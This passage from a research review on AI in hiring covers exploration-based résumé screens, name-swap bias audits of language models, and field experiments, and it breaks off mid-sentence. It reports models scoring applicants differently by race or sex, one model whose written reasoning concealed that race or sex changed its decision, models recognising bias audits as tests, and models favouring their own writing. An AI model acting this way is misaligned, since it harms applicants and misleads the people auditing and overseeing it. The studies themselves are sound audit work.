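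An interview may produce a hire, and also shows the firm how applicants with similar résumés tend to do. Supervised learning leaves out the value of this information because it ranks applicants only by their predicted chance of success. Retraining the screen after each batch of interviews doesn't solve the problem, because the new data cover only people the screen already ranked highly.

The upper-confidence-bound rule, which goes back to work by Lai and Robbins in 1985, adds a bonus for uncertainty:

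score = predicted chance of a hire + 1.96 × standard error of the prediction

The standard error measures how far the prediction is likely to be from the truth. With a multiplier of 1.96, the score is the top of a 95% confidence interval, so the rule ranks people by an optimistic estimate of their chances.

Suppose applicants A and B each have a predicted 20% chance of being hired if interviewed. The firm has interviewed 400 people like A and only 25 like B. For a hiring rate p based on n interviews, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n).

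| | Applicant A | Applicant B |
|---|---|---|
| Similar people interviewed | 400 | 25 |
| Similar people hired | 80 | 5 |
| Predicted chance of a hire | 20% | 20% |
| Standard error | 2 points | 8 points |
| Bonus | 3.9 points | 15.7 points |
| Score | 23.9% | 35.7% |

Supervised learning would rank A and B equally, but the upper-confidence-bound rule ranks B well above A. Suppose the firm then interviews 75 more people like B. If it hires 15 of them, the prediction stays at 20%, the bonus halves and B's score falls to 27.8%. If it hires only 3, the prediction drops to 8% and the score to 13.3%, so the firm goes back to interviewing people like A. If it hires 27, the prediction rises to 32%, and supervised learning would now also rank people like B higher. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a general version of the rule, in which halving the bonus likewise takes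 about four times as much data.

The bonus matters most when a group's early results are poor by chance. If the firm had hired 4 of the first 25 people like B instead of 5, their predicted chance would be 16%. Supervised learning would then rank everyone like A above everyone like B, and as long as enough people like A applied, the firm would never learn more about B's group. But if the true rate for people like B were 30%, a start at least this poor would happen about 9% of the time. Under the upper-confidence-bound rule, B would score 30.4% and get the interview.

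Because real applicants differ in many ways at once, Li and colleagues' bonus measures how unusual an applicant's 106 recorded features are compared with the training data. It gives the most weight to features that vary little in that data. Race is one of the features, but an uncommon degree or work history also increases the bonus.

### The company and its records

The company, an unnamed Fortune 500 firm, was hiring for professional jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. Li and colleagues had 88,666 applications from January 2016 to April 2019. Recruiters decided whom to interview using only the information applicants submitted online. They rejected about 95% of applicants, and about 10% of interviews led to a hire.

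Li and colleagues trained a supervised-learning screen and an exploring screen on the interviews from 2016 and 2017. Each screen then chose from the 39,947 people who applied from January 2018 on, picking as many as the recruiters had interviewed. Both screens predicted whether the company would hire an applicant after an interview, meaning that it made an offer and the applicant accepted. They started with identical predictions and differed only in the exploring screen's bonus. After every 100 applicants, Li and colleagues retrained each screen on the outcomes of its choices, where the company had recorded them.

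The predictions were only moderately accurate. When comparing an interviewee the company had hired with one it had not, the initial model ranked the hired one higher 64% of the time.

### Who would have got an interview

The table compares the people each method selected for interview. Hiring yield is the share of interviewed applicants the company hires. The recruiters' yield comes directly from the records, while the other yields are estimates.

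| | Black or Hispanic | White | Asian | Hiring yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 13.3% | 28.5% | 58.2% | – |
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 33.8% | 56.8% | 10% |
| Supervised learning | 4.2% | 40.2% | 55.5% | 32% |
| Exploration | 24.3% | 33.0% | 42.6% | 27% |
| Exploration, race and sex hidden | 14.1% | 22.6% | 63.3% | slightly below 27% |
| Supervised learning with quotas | 18.6% | 23.7% | 57.7% | about 10% |

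Black and Hispanic applicants received only slightly larger bonuses on average. But the screens selected fewer than 6% of applicants, and when so few pass, a small change in scores can have a large effect on a group's share of those selected.

Women made up 34% of the people recruiters interviewed. Exploration raised that share to 38% and supervised learning raised it to 41%, even though supervised learning cut Black and Hispanic applicants' share by more than half. Women were already about a third of applicants in the training data, so there was less to learn about them by exploring.

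Li and colleagues also trained versions of the screens to predict job offers, whether or not applicants accepted them. Black and Hispanic applicants then made up about 15% of those selected under exploration and below 2% under supervised learning.

### Estimating results for people nobody interviewed

Li and colleagues deal with the selective labels problem, here the lack of outcomes for people whom recruiters rejected, in three ways.

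One test used only the 2,275 people whom recruiters interviewed in 2018 and 2019. Li and colleagues modelled the recruiters' choices and used the model to rank these people by how strongly recruiters would favour them. They then compared the top half of this ranking with the exploring screen's top half. The company had hired 17% of the people who were only in the exploring screen's top half, compared with 6% of those who were only in the recruiter model's top half. Supervised learning did about as well as exploration.

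This comparison uses real outcomes, but it applies to the whole applicant pool only if scores predict hiring equally well among applicants recruiters rejected. The test would understate recruiters' skill if they are good at removing the weakest applicants but poor at ranking the rest.

Li and colleagues also estimate outcomes for everyone a screen selected, by giving more weight to interviewed people who resemble those whom recruiters usually rejected. This method produces the yields of 27% and 32%. Suppose a screen selects 100 people. Sixty are of a type that recruiters interview half the time, so 30 of them had interviews, and the company hired 9. The other 40 are of a type that recruiters interview one time in ten, so 4 had interviews, and the company hired 1. Each hire of the familiar type counts twice and each hire of the unfamiliar type counts ten times:

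estimated yield = (9 × 2 + 1 × 10) / 100 = 28%

If the company had hired one more of those four people, the estimate would be 38%. Estimates for an exploring screen are especially sensitive to single hires because the screen favors applicants with few precedents.

The reweighting assumes that recruiters did not act on useful information missing from the data, and that everyone a screen selected had some chance of an interview. Li and colleagues find both assumptions plausible. Recruiters generally could not see cover letters, but they could see the name of an applicant's university, while the data recorded only its rank and region. No selected applicant had an estimated chance of an interview at or near zero.

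To test whether recruiters could spot promising applicants in ways the data missed, Li and colleagues use the fact that the company assigned applications to recruiters at random. A recruiter at the 75th percentile of leniency passed 50% more applicants than one at the 25th. If recruiters had this ability, the strict ones should have chosen candidates who did better in interviews, but their candidates did no better.

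The random assignment also makes it possible to study borderline applicants, whom a lenient recruiter would interview and a strict one would not. This analysis assumes that a recruiter's leniency affects hiring only by determining who gets an interview, and that lenient recruiters would interview everyone whom strict ones would. The table splits these applicants by whether a screen scored them above or below the median.

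| Borderline applicants | Low exploration score | High exploration score | Low supervised-learning score | High supervised-learning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hired after an interview | 6.3% | 8.5% | 5.6% | 8.5% |
| Black or Hispanic | 6.9% | 9.8% | 13.9% | 4.5% |
| Women | 30.9% | 41.3% | 34.3% | 37.7% |

Li and colleagues conclude that following the exploration score in borderline cases would improve both yield and diversity. The figures are consistent with this but do not establish it. If the two halves are treated as independent samples, the standard error is about 2.9 points for the 2.2-point difference in hiring and about 3.0 points for the 2.9-point difference in the Black and Hispanic share. There is much clearer evidence that following supervised learning would reduce the number of Black and Hispanic interviewees.

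The screens outperform the recruiters under all three methods, and the methods have different weaknesses, so it is fairly likely that a screen could have raised the company's yield. It is less certain that a screen could have nearly tripled it. Even among interviewees whom both screens ranked in their top quarter, the company hired only 23%. The screens would choose more selectively from the full pool, which could explain the higher estimates, but those estimates also depend on the weights.

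### Hiding race and sex

An employer might not be able to use the main version of the exploring screen, because it uses race and sex as inputs and US law forbids adjusting scores by either. Li and colleagues therefore tested a version without those inputs. It gave Black and Hispanic applicants 14% of interviews, less than the main version's 24% but still more than recruiters gave them, and the yield fell only slightly.

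The share of Asian applicants changed the most, rising from 43% to 63%. In the original version, being Asian counted as a common feature and reduced the bonus. With race hidden, these applicants' less common education and work histories made them look more unusual. The original model had also given Asian applicants less credit than others for attending a highly ranked university, and hiding race prevented this.

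Exploration can therefore increase diversity without using race directly, although the inputs included the region where an applicant studied, which correlates with race and ethnicity. The employer has little control over which groups benefit.

### Why quotas did worse

Li and colleagues also combined supervised learning with quotas that matched the make-up of the applicant pool. The estimated yield was about 10%, no better than the recruiters'. Each round had 100 applicants and only about six interviews, so the quota meant choosing about one Black or Hispanic applicant per round, however strong or weak that round's applicants were. They attribute the low yield to this fixed timing, whereas the exploring screen could choose several in one round and none in the next. Because the quota was rounded up to a whole person, it produced a Black and Hispanic share of 18.6%, above the 13.3% in the pool.

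This is surprising, because in theory a modest quota should do a firm very little harm. Overall, the quotas moved about one interview in six from white applicants to other groups. Even if the company would have hired everyone who lost an interview and nobody who gained one, this would have lowered the yield from 32% only as far as about 15%. The rest of the drop must come from estimation error or from changes that don't show in the totals, such as swaps in opposite directions in different rounds. The result is a good argument against applying a quota to six interviews at a time, but it is little evidence about an employer that balances its interviews over several months.

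### How quickly the screen learns

During the 16 months of real data, the share of Black and Hispanic applicants whom the exploring screen selected did not trend downward. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that these applicants did well enough in interviews to justify their selection. But Li and colleagues found no evidence that either screen learned much during the period.

The simulated screens could learn from an applicant they picked only if recruiters had interviewed that person. Suppose the exploring screen picked 50 theatre graduates and recruiters had interviewed 5 of them. Li and colleagues could add only those 5 outcomes to the training data, so the bonus for theatre graduates would remain larger than if the company had interviewed all 50. A screen in real use would reduce its bonuses sooner, so the 24.3% share may be higher than a real employer would see after the first few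 months, unless the interviews went well enough to raise the predictions.

To study learning directly, Li and colleagues kept the real applicants but gave them artificial outcomes, so every applicant a screen chose had a known outcome, as in real use. In one simulation, Black applicants' chance of being hired if interviewed rose steadily during 2018, reaching 100% by the end of the year, while other groups' chances stayed the same. At several dates during the year, Li and colleagues had each screen rank the same people, who had applied between January and April 2019, so changes in the ranking could come only from what the screen had learned.

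The exploring screen quickly began to select more Black applicants, at first mainly because of the bonus. As successful interviews accumulated, its predictions caught up, and it would then have selected even more Black applicants on predictions alone, because it was still giving bonuses to other groups. By the end of the year it selected almost only Black applicants. Supervised learning eventually reached a similar yield but took much longer, because it started with so few Black applicants to learn from. The difference between the screens was smaller when Hispanic applicants improved, and smaller still for white and Asian applicants, whom both screens already selected in large numbers.

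When Li and colleagues made Black or Hispanic applicants' chances fall instead, the exploring screen soon selected far fewer of them, though it kept selecting a small number to check whether they had improved. Unlike a quota, exploration therefore doesn't guarantee any group a minimum share. The simulated changes were extreme, and a screen would need much longer to detect a rise from, say, 10% to 13%.

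### Whether diversity and quality conflict

Li and colleagues argue that a firm need not choose between diversity and quality. Their estimates support this for a firm that currently relies on recruiters like the ones they studied, who were apparently well below the productivity-diversity frontier. A firm that already uses supervised learning does face a tradeoff if it adds exploration. Over 2,275 interviews, a yield of 27% instead of 32% means about 114 fewer hires, alongside about 460 more interviews with Black and Hispanic applicants. The drop in yield may be temporary, since the two screens had almost the same estimated yield by the end of the period, but the estimates were too noisy to distinguish the screens at any point.

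The simulation keeps the number of interviews fixed, but a company with a fixed number of vacancies would probably hold fewer interviews if more of them led to hires. The recruiters needed 2,275 interviews to make about 230 hires, and 214 of those interviews went to Black and Hispanic applicants. At a yield of 27%, the company would need only about 850 interviews. If 24.3% of them still went to Black and Hispanic applicants, that would be about 207 people, slightly fewer than before, even though their share of interviews would be much larger.

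A larger share of interviews also may not lead to an equally large share of jobs. Black and Hispanic applicants received 9.4% of the recruiters' interviews but made up under 5% of the company's hires, which suggests that the company hired them about half as often as other interviewees. If that ratio also held under exploration, they would receive 24% of interviews but make up about 14% of hires, which is still about three times their existing share.

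The screens also learn from the company's own hiring decisions, which may be biased or mistaken. Job performance would be a better measure, but only 296 of the nearly 49,000 applicants in the training data had performance ratings, too few to train a model. Li and colleagues instead checked whether the scores predicted success among people the company had hired. Among 180 people with ratings, those whom recruiters would have favoured most were less likely to receive the top rating, while the exploration score was not clearly related to ratings. Among 233 people with promotion data, those with higher exploration scores were more likely to be promoted. These results give no sign that recruiters were accepting a lower yield to find better workers, but the samples are small and include only people who passed every stage of hiring.

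### Who pays for exploration

Li and colleagues found no report of a firm using exploration, even though it worked well in simulations. One reason may be that the firm that explores bears the cost, while others share the benefit.

Komiyama and Noda (2020), in *On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning*, analyse a market of this kind. Each firm in turn hires one worker and can see how all previous hires turned out. Majority and minority workers are equally skilled, and no firm is prejudiced, but firms must learn from those outcomes how to interpret each group's credentials. If the first few minority hires do badly by chance, later firms underrate the whole group, stop hiring from it and never discover the mistake.

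The size of the minority determines whether the market recovers. If every vacancy attracts one applicant from each group, the majority applicant is sometimes weak enough that a firm hires the minority one, and firms gradually correct their estimates. If each minority applicant competes with many majority applicants, at least one of the majority applicants usually looks better. Komiyama and Noda prove that the danger of permanent exclusion remains substantial once the number of majority applicants per vacancy exceeds log₂ of the total number of hires. For 1,000 hires, the threshold is about ten majority applicants for each minority one.

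Komiyama and Noda propose that the government pay firms the difference between an applicant's upper confidence bound and predicted skill, so that firms choose as the upper-confidence-bound rule would. The total loss from bad hiring then grows roughly with the square root of the number of hires instead of in proportion to it, so 100 times as many hires would bring only about ten times the loss. The subsidy can end once firms have enough data, because ordinary variation among applicants then keeps them learning. Komiyama and Noda are less enthusiastic about the Rooney Rule and favour using it only temporarily. Interviewing a minority finalist can reveal that firms have underrated the group, but it can also take a place from a stronger majority applicant.

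A large employer gains more from trying unfamiliar applicants than the small firms in this model do, because it can use what it learns in its own later hiring. Its individual recruiters may still have little reason to spend time on an applicant who is probably weaker. Hedden and Raghavan raise the same concern about job platforms, whose users want the best candidates now and gain little from helping the platform serve others later. In their simulations, people repeatedly choose whichever of two options has the better record. People collectively identify the better option more reliably when they are divided into separate groups that don't share information, because bad luck in one group doesn't put everyone off. If many employers share a screen that never explores, an unlucky start for one type of applicant could therefore affect hiring at all of them.

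If every employer explored unfamiliar applicants, each would probably benefit less, because they would compete for the same overlooked candidates. Li and colleagues acknowledge this, but their simulation of one company cannot measure it.

### Later work

*Making the Cut* (2019) applied bandit methods to recruiting before Li and colleagues did, using them for interviews held in several tiers. *Sequential Hiring of Contingent Workers Through Learning-Based Optimization* (2026) measures quality more directly, by temporary workers' output instead of the hiring decision. The firm calculates an upper and a lower bound on each worker's productivity. The upper bound for a possible replacement minus the lower bound for a current worker is the most the firm could plausibly gain from a swap. This approach suits jobs with measurable output and short contracts better than the professional jobs in Li and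 colleagues' data.

*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) studies how to monitor fairness while a system learns. It shows that when a fairness measure depends on people's true outcomes, as equalized odds does, looking only at accepted people gives the system a flawed target. The paper uses predictions to fill in the missing outcomes.

None of this work repeats the simulation at a second company, and no one appears to have published a live trial of a résumé screen that explores. Li and colleagues describe the ideal test as an experiment that randomly assigns each application to recruiters, a supervised learning algorithm or an exploring algorithm. The employer would then interview everyone each method selected, so the comparison would no longer depend on reweighting a small number of unusual applicants.

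## Controlled tests of language models that judge résumés

Language models can score résumés without an employer's hiring records, so researchers can test them without the employer's help. They give a model two résumés that differ only in the applicant's name or another sign of race or sex, and compare the scores. Tests published in 2024 gave conflicting results about which groups the models favoured. Tests in 2026 mostly found small gaps or none in newer models, and the clearest remaining gaps favoured Black and female applicants. All these tests are simpler than a real screen, and a model that passes one can still produce a lopsided shortlist.

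### What a name swap isolates

Economists developed the method to study human employers. In an experiment published in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés. Résumés with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. Nothing else differed systematically, so the names must have caused the gap. Language models make the method much cheaper because a researcher can submit one résumé under dozens of names and get a score for each.

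A name swap cannot detect a disadvantage that comes from the rest of the résumé. Suppose a model ignores names and passes 40% of applicants without an employment gap and 10% of those with one. If 40% of women and 10% of men have a gap, the model passes 28% of women and 37% of men, an impact ratio of 0.76. The test would still show no bias, because changing the name on a résumé doesn't change its score.

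Hiding applicants' names may do little to change how language models rate different racial groups and sexes. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), Gaebler, Goel and colleagues removed names, pronouns and other obvious signs of race and sex from real applications for teaching jobs. The impact ratios hardly changed, and a simple statistical model could still predict applicants' race and sex quite accurately from the remaining text.

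### The tests of 2024

*Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) tested three embedding models, which turn text into numbers so that software can measure how similar two texts are. The study used 554 résumés and 571 job descriptions from nine occupations, and put a name typical of Black or white men or women at the top of each résumé. It then shortlisted the 10% of résumés most similar to each job description. There were 27 tests, one for each model in each occupation. White names did significantly better in 85% of tests and Black names in 9%. Men's names did better in 52% and women's in 11%. White men's names did better than Black men's in every test.

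These percentages show how often a gap was statistically significant, not how large it was. They also depend on the choice of names. The white names were about five and a half times as common as the Black names in a large collection of text, roughly in line with the two groups' shares of the US population. When Wilson and Caliskan chose equally common names instead, Black names did better in 52% of tests and white names in 22%. The models may have responded to how common a name was, not to race. If so, they would still tend to disadvantage minority applicants, because names typical of a minority are usually less common.

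Gaebler and colleagues used the résumés and transcribed video interviews of 801 people who had applied to a Texas school district. They made eight versions of each application, one for each combination of four races and two sexes. They then asked eight models that follow written instructions, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet, for a hiring recommendation from 1 to 5. On average, the models rated women moderately higher than men, and generally rated Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants moderately higher than white ones. With GPT-3.5, the pattern persisted when the researchers reworded the prompt, left out the interviews, told the model to follow US anti-discrimination guidelines, or replaced the diverse Texas district with a mostly white one in West Virginia.

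In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2024) generated about 361,000 fictitious résumés for 20 entry-level jobs, assigned names and qualifications at random, and had GPT-3.5 score each résumé from 0 to 100. Compared with white men, Black women scored 0.38 points higher, white women 0.22 points higher and Black men 0.30 points lower. Comparing all Black applicants with all white applicants would have shown a gap of only 0.07 points, because Black women's higher scores largely offset Black men's lower scores.

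The researchers later added four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and published the results in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025. Their VoxDev summary, *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), reports that all five models gave women higher scores and most gave Black men lower scores than white men. In *JobFair* (2024), seven of ten models also scored men's résumés lower than women's in at least one industry.

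### How a small gap changes a shortlist

The effect of a 0.3-point gap on a 100-point scale depends on how many applicants pass. An and colleagues considered a cut-off of 80 points, which about 35% of résumés reached. A Black man's chance of passing was 1.4 percentage points lower than that of a similar white man. If scores follow a bell curve, this corresponds to a gap of about 0.04 standard deviations. The table applies that gap to 5,000 white men and 5,000 Black men with the same qualifications.

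| | 35% of applicants pass | 5% of applicants pass |
|---|---|---|
| White men shortlisted | 1,785 | 260 |
| Black men shortlisted | 1,715 | 240 |
| Black men's share of the shortlist | 49% | 48% |
| Impact ratio | 0.96 | 0.92 |

The shortfall for Black men rises from 4% to 8% when fewer applicants pass. With a higher cut-off, a larger share of the successful applicants only just clear it, so a small deduction is enough to remove them. A gap of about 0.21 standard deviations would lower the impact ratio to 0.8 if 35% of applicants pass, but a gap of only 0.11 would do so if 5% pass.

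Even with 10,000 applicants, neither gap in the table would be statistically significant (z is about 1.5 and 0.9), so an employer would be unlikely to notice either gap in its own records. An and colleagues could detect them because they scored so many résumés.

### Realistic prompts and attempts to remove bias

Early tests suggested that employers could prevent bias by telling the model not to discriminate. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that such instructions fail when the prompt is more like one an employer would write. They gave models real IT résumés under different names and asked whether to interview each applicant. Every prompt included one of four anti-bias instructions.

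Karvonen and Marks found that, with a simple prompt, interview rates for Black and white applicants differed by about two percentage points or less. When they added Meta's name and location and a description of its culture from its careers pages, the gap rose to 11 points in favour of Black applicants with Mistral Small, and to between 6 and 9 points with GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Asking the three commercial models to write out their reasoning before answering removed the gap, but it returned when the prompt also said to accept only applicants in the top 10%.

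Whenever a clear gap appeared, it favoured Black over white applicants and women over men. The gap was about as large without the diversity-friendly phrases in Meta's description, which Karvonen and Marks had suspected of causing it. Even when résumés were anonymised, models favoured members of alumni networks at Howard and Morehouse, two historically Black institutions, over those at Georgetown and Emory.

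A recruiter who read the models' written reasoning would have seen no sign of the bias. Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the applicant's race or sex on 63 résumés, but its reasoning never mentioned either.

Karvonen and Marks then edited the models' internal calculations. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called activations. The edit works in three steps:

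1. Run example texts about Black and white people through the model and average the activations for each group.
2. Treat the difference between the two averages, after rescaling, as the direction that represents race, and find the midpoint between the groups along it.
3. When the model reads a résumé, move its activations to that midpoint and leave everything else unchanged.

In symbols, if v is the activations, u the direction (with length 1) and b the midpoint, then

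edited v = v − (v · u − b) × u

If texts about white people average 1 along this direction and texts about Black people average 3, the edit sets every résumé's value to 2. Karvonen and Marks did the same for sex. The remaining gaps were always below 2.5 points and usually below 1, even when only the college indicated race. Scores on a general test of knowledge fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points, depending on the model.

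The edit requires access to the model's internals, so an employer that uses a commercial model over the internet cannot apply it. It also targets only the model's use of race and sex. If the model gives lower scores to applicants with employment gaps, and women have more of these gaps, women would probably still be at a disadvantage.

### Tests of newer models

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) compared 14 models released between 2023 and 2026. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of profiles, identical except that one had a typically Black name and the other a typically white name, and decided whether to offer each candidate a phone interview. GPT-3.5, the only model from 2023, approved candidates with white names 2.1 percentage points more often, slightly more than the 1.6-point gap that Kline and colleagues had found among large US employers. Of the 13 newer models, nine favoured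 candidates with Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no significant gap.

The results for sex were similar. GPT-3.5 favoured men by 1.9 points, while 10 of the 12 newer models tested favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or sex.

Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' efforts to correct bias first overshot and later came closer to neutrality. The evidence is thin, because it includes only one model from 2023 and the return to neutrality is clearest in a single company's models. GPT-3.5 also favoured women in An and colleagues' test, and it favoured both women and minorities in the test by Gaebler and colleagues. The teams may have used different versions of GPT-3.5, but their résumés and questions differed too, so a model's age cannot be the whole explanation.

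Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested whether the form of the question changes how five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, treat minorities. In an earlier study of charitable aid, the same models had favoured minority claimants when rating them one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking them side by side. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* looked for this reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage, using 12 basic profiles for each field and 40 names. The models rated each profile from 1 to 5, made a yes-or-no decision and ranked candidates in groups of four.

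The reversal did not appear, and none of the 36 planned comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In hiring, the shortlisting rates for Black and white names differed by 0.2 percentage points and averaged 56%. Ratings were about 0.04 standard deviations higher for Black names, though this could be due to chance. If real, this gap would be as large as the one in the table above but in the opposite direction, and would give white applicants an impact ratio of about 0.92 when 5% of applicants pass.

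A candidate's position in the list affected their ranking at least as much as race did. Candidates listed first ranked 0.11 places higher on average. In standard deviations, this was about twice the largest demographic effect, although the difference between the two was not statistically significant.

The test also showed that models can recognize an audit. When four identical résumés appeared together under names of different races, the models always ranked them equal. When asked what the request was for, they described it as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. They gave the same answers when the résumés differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the ties may reflect identical content. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore based their ranking results on groups of candidates with different qualifications. The models volunteered that these were fairness tests only 2% of the time.

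Both 2026 studies used simpler prompts than those that had produced the large gaps a year earlier. Gao and colleagues named the employer but did not describe its culture or selectivity, and Vohra and Ravikiran kept their prompts minimal. The models that Karvonen and Marks tested had also looked nearly unbiased with simple prompts, so the newer results don't show that current models would stay neutral with an employer's own prompts.

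### Why the directions differ

Differences in training probably explain some of the disagreement. Embedding models learn to match similar texts, whereas chatbots get further training to make their answers acceptable. In *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025), the published version of their study, Gaebler and colleagues suggest that attempts to correct bias during this further training may have produced the tilt towards women and minorities. They did not test this explanation, but it fits the contrast with Wilson and Caliskan's embedding models.

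*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes work by Tonneau and colleagues, who used 14.8 million prompts to compare different ways of indicating the same group. Both the size and the direction of the measured bias depended on which one they used. Names suggest social class and foreign origin as well as race, and swapping names cannot separate the effects of the three.

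Results can depend on what a named résumé is compared with. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared named résumés with nameless copies. One Gemini model scored an underqualified applicant lower with a name than without one, whether the name was male or female, and whether it was Black, Hispanic or white. A Claude model scored a well-qualified applicant higher with either a male or a female name than with none. A test that only compares one name with another would miss these effects.

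Gaps by race can also depend on the wording of the job advertisement. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), six models played job-seekers and rated their interest in a job from 1 to 10. When the advertisement contained coded exclusionary language, Black personas gave the lowest ratings, about 6.8 for both men and women. Ratings from men and women of the same race differed by at most 0.16 points. This experiment concerns who might apply rather than whom a screen would pass.

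### Models that prefer their own writing

A screen can also favour applicants because of the software they used to write their résumés. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, had several language models rewrite only the opening summaries of 2,245 résumés that people had written before AI writing tools became common. Each model then picked the stronger of its own summary and the human one, without seeing the rest of the résumé.

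After adjusting for differences in length, style and content, Xu and colleagues found that the major models preferred their own summaries by a margin of 67% to 82%. The margin is the chance that a model picks its own text minus the chance that it picks the other, so 82% means it picked its own 91% of the time. Preferences for their own summaries over other models' were less consistent. DeepSeek-V3 preferred its own to Llama 3.3's by 69% and to GPT-4o's by 28%, while GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 had no consistent preference.

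Some of the preference for AI summaries may reflect better writing that the adjustments missed. Xu and colleagues also asked 18 people to judge which summaries were better, but each person saw only 30 pairs.

In simulated shortlisting for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own résumés. The advantage was largest in business fields such as sales and accounting.

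This could affect diversity if some groups use AI more than others. Suppose 60% of men and 40% of women write their résumés with the employer's model, the rest write their own, and the model's users are 60% more likely to pass. Women's impact ratio would then be 0.91 even if they were as well qualified as men. A test that changes only the names on résumés would not detect this gap.

Xu and colleagues tested two separate remedies, instructing the model to ignore who or what had written the résumé and taking a majority vote that included smaller models with a weaker preference for their own text. These reduced the preference for AI over human summaries by 17% to 63%. *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance* (2026) reports that models also favour applicants who express trust in AI over equally qualified applicants who do not.

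### Whether people correct a biased recommendation

Many employers expect recruiters to catch a screen's mistakes. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested that expectation with 528 people, who completed 1,526 screening tasks. In each task, a participant had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three candidates to interview. The researchers matched the candidates' work histories for quality and used names and membership of student and cultural groups to indicate race. All the candidates were men.

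Each participant completed one task without recommendations and three with recommendations that appeared to come from an AI system. The researchers made these recommendations balanced in one task, moderately biased in another and severely biased in the third. They based the moderate bias on that of real embedding models. In both biased tasks, the recommendations favoured white applicants for some participants and non-white applicants for others.

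Without recommendations, or with balanced ones, participants chose white and non-white applicants at about the same rate. When the recommendations favoured one group, participants chose that group up to 90% of the time, whichever group it was. According to HR Dive, their choices matched the recommendations when the bias was moderate, and were only slightly less biased than the recommendations when it was severe. The recommendations influenced even some participants who thought them poor or unimportant.

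Previous experience with hiring or AI made no difference, but taking an implicit association test beforehand increased the selection of applicants who did not fit the stereotype for the job by 13%. The test measures how quickly a person links race with social status.

The candidates were about equally good, so participants gave up little by following the recommendations. A recruiter might object more often if the software passed over a clearly stronger applicant. But a small bias mostly affects applicants near the cut-off, who are also hard to tell apart. Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* argues that rules requiring a person to take part in the decision are therefore not enough.

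### From a tested model to a hiring product

None of these studies tested a complete hiring product as an employer would use it. Products often apply fixed filters, such as a required degree, before a model scores anyone, and a filter can cause adverse impact without using names. The vendor and employer also add their own instructions, which can create or remove gaps compared with a simple test.

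Some products summarise résumés as well as scoring them. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) found that the tone of these summaries can vary with the applicant's name. In one pair, GPT-4o-mini linked the same background to an "innovative environment" under one name and to "communicative aspects" of the job under another. This pair was chosen for its large difference, so it isn't typical. Still, such wording could influence a hiring manager who reads only the summary, even if the model gives both applicants the same score.

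Human review can also change the result, but only for applicants whom a person considers. Surati and colleagues interviewed a recruiter who never looks at rejected applications and so cannot reinstate anyone the screen wrongly removed.

A test of a model on its own is therefore weak evidence about a product, whether or not it finds bias. An employer would learn more by running name swaps through the whole product, with its own instructions, job advertisements and cut-off, but would need a large sample. In Gao and colleagues' test, GPT-3.5 gave different answers to the two profiles in 5.8% of pairs. At that rate, an employer would need about 4,500 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting a one-percentage-point gap.

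Vohra and Ravikiran recommend testing several question formats and planting a known bias to check that the test can find it. The employer would also have to repeat the test whenever the vendor changed models. In Gao and colleagues' data, one Llama model favoured Black names by 3.0 points, while a larger one released four months later showed no clear gap. The employer would still need to compare selection rates among its real applicants to find out whether employment gaps, writing style or other parts of the résumé put a group at a disadvantage.

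## Field experiments with AI scores and AI interviews

Field experiments randomly assign real applicants or recruiters to different procedures, so they can measure how people react to a screen, which researchers using simulations or name swaps have to assume. In the trials so far, AI tools mostly led employers to applicants who did better at later stages, and the tools rated women at least as highly as human evaluators did. But in two of the trials, at least half of the applicants dropped out when they had to complete an automated interview, women slightly more often than men. A screen's effect on diversity therefore depends on who finishes the application as well as on whom the screen selects.

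### A model that learned from inconsistent recruiters

Cowgill (2020), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, reports an early trial at a large company hiring software engineers. The company trained a model on past applications to predict who would pass its interviews. The experiment randomly selected cases in which the model overrode experienced human screeners' decisions about whom to interview. Neither the interviewers nor the candidates knew whether the model or a screener had made the choice.

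Candidates whom only the model picked were 14% more likely to pass the interview and get an offer than those picked by both the model and the screeners, even though one would expect the candidates picked by both to be the strongest. The model-only candidates were also 18% more likely to accept an offer, and those who joined were 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more productive.

The model increased the hiring of women, racial minorities, graduates of less selective colleges, and people without a referral or experience. The gains in productivity came from these non-traditional candidates. Part of their advantage was in leadership and cultural fit, which people often assume only a human can judge.

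It may seem odd that a model trained on biased decisions could improve on them. Cowgill explains it with a recruiter who repeatedly chooses between two types of candidate. The stronger type passes the interview with probability p₁ and the weaker type with a lower probability p₀. The recruiter earns a reward r if the candidate passes, but also gets a private benefit b from choosing the weaker type. Mood and other accidents add random noise to each decision. The recruiter chooses the stronger type when

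r × p₁ + noise > r × p₀ + b

Call the share of decisions that go to the stronger type q. The training data record only whether a candidate got an offer, so everyone the recruiter passed over counts as a failure. The recorded success rate is q × p₁ for the stronger type and (1 − q) × p₀ for the weaker one. A model fitted to these data favours the stronger type only if

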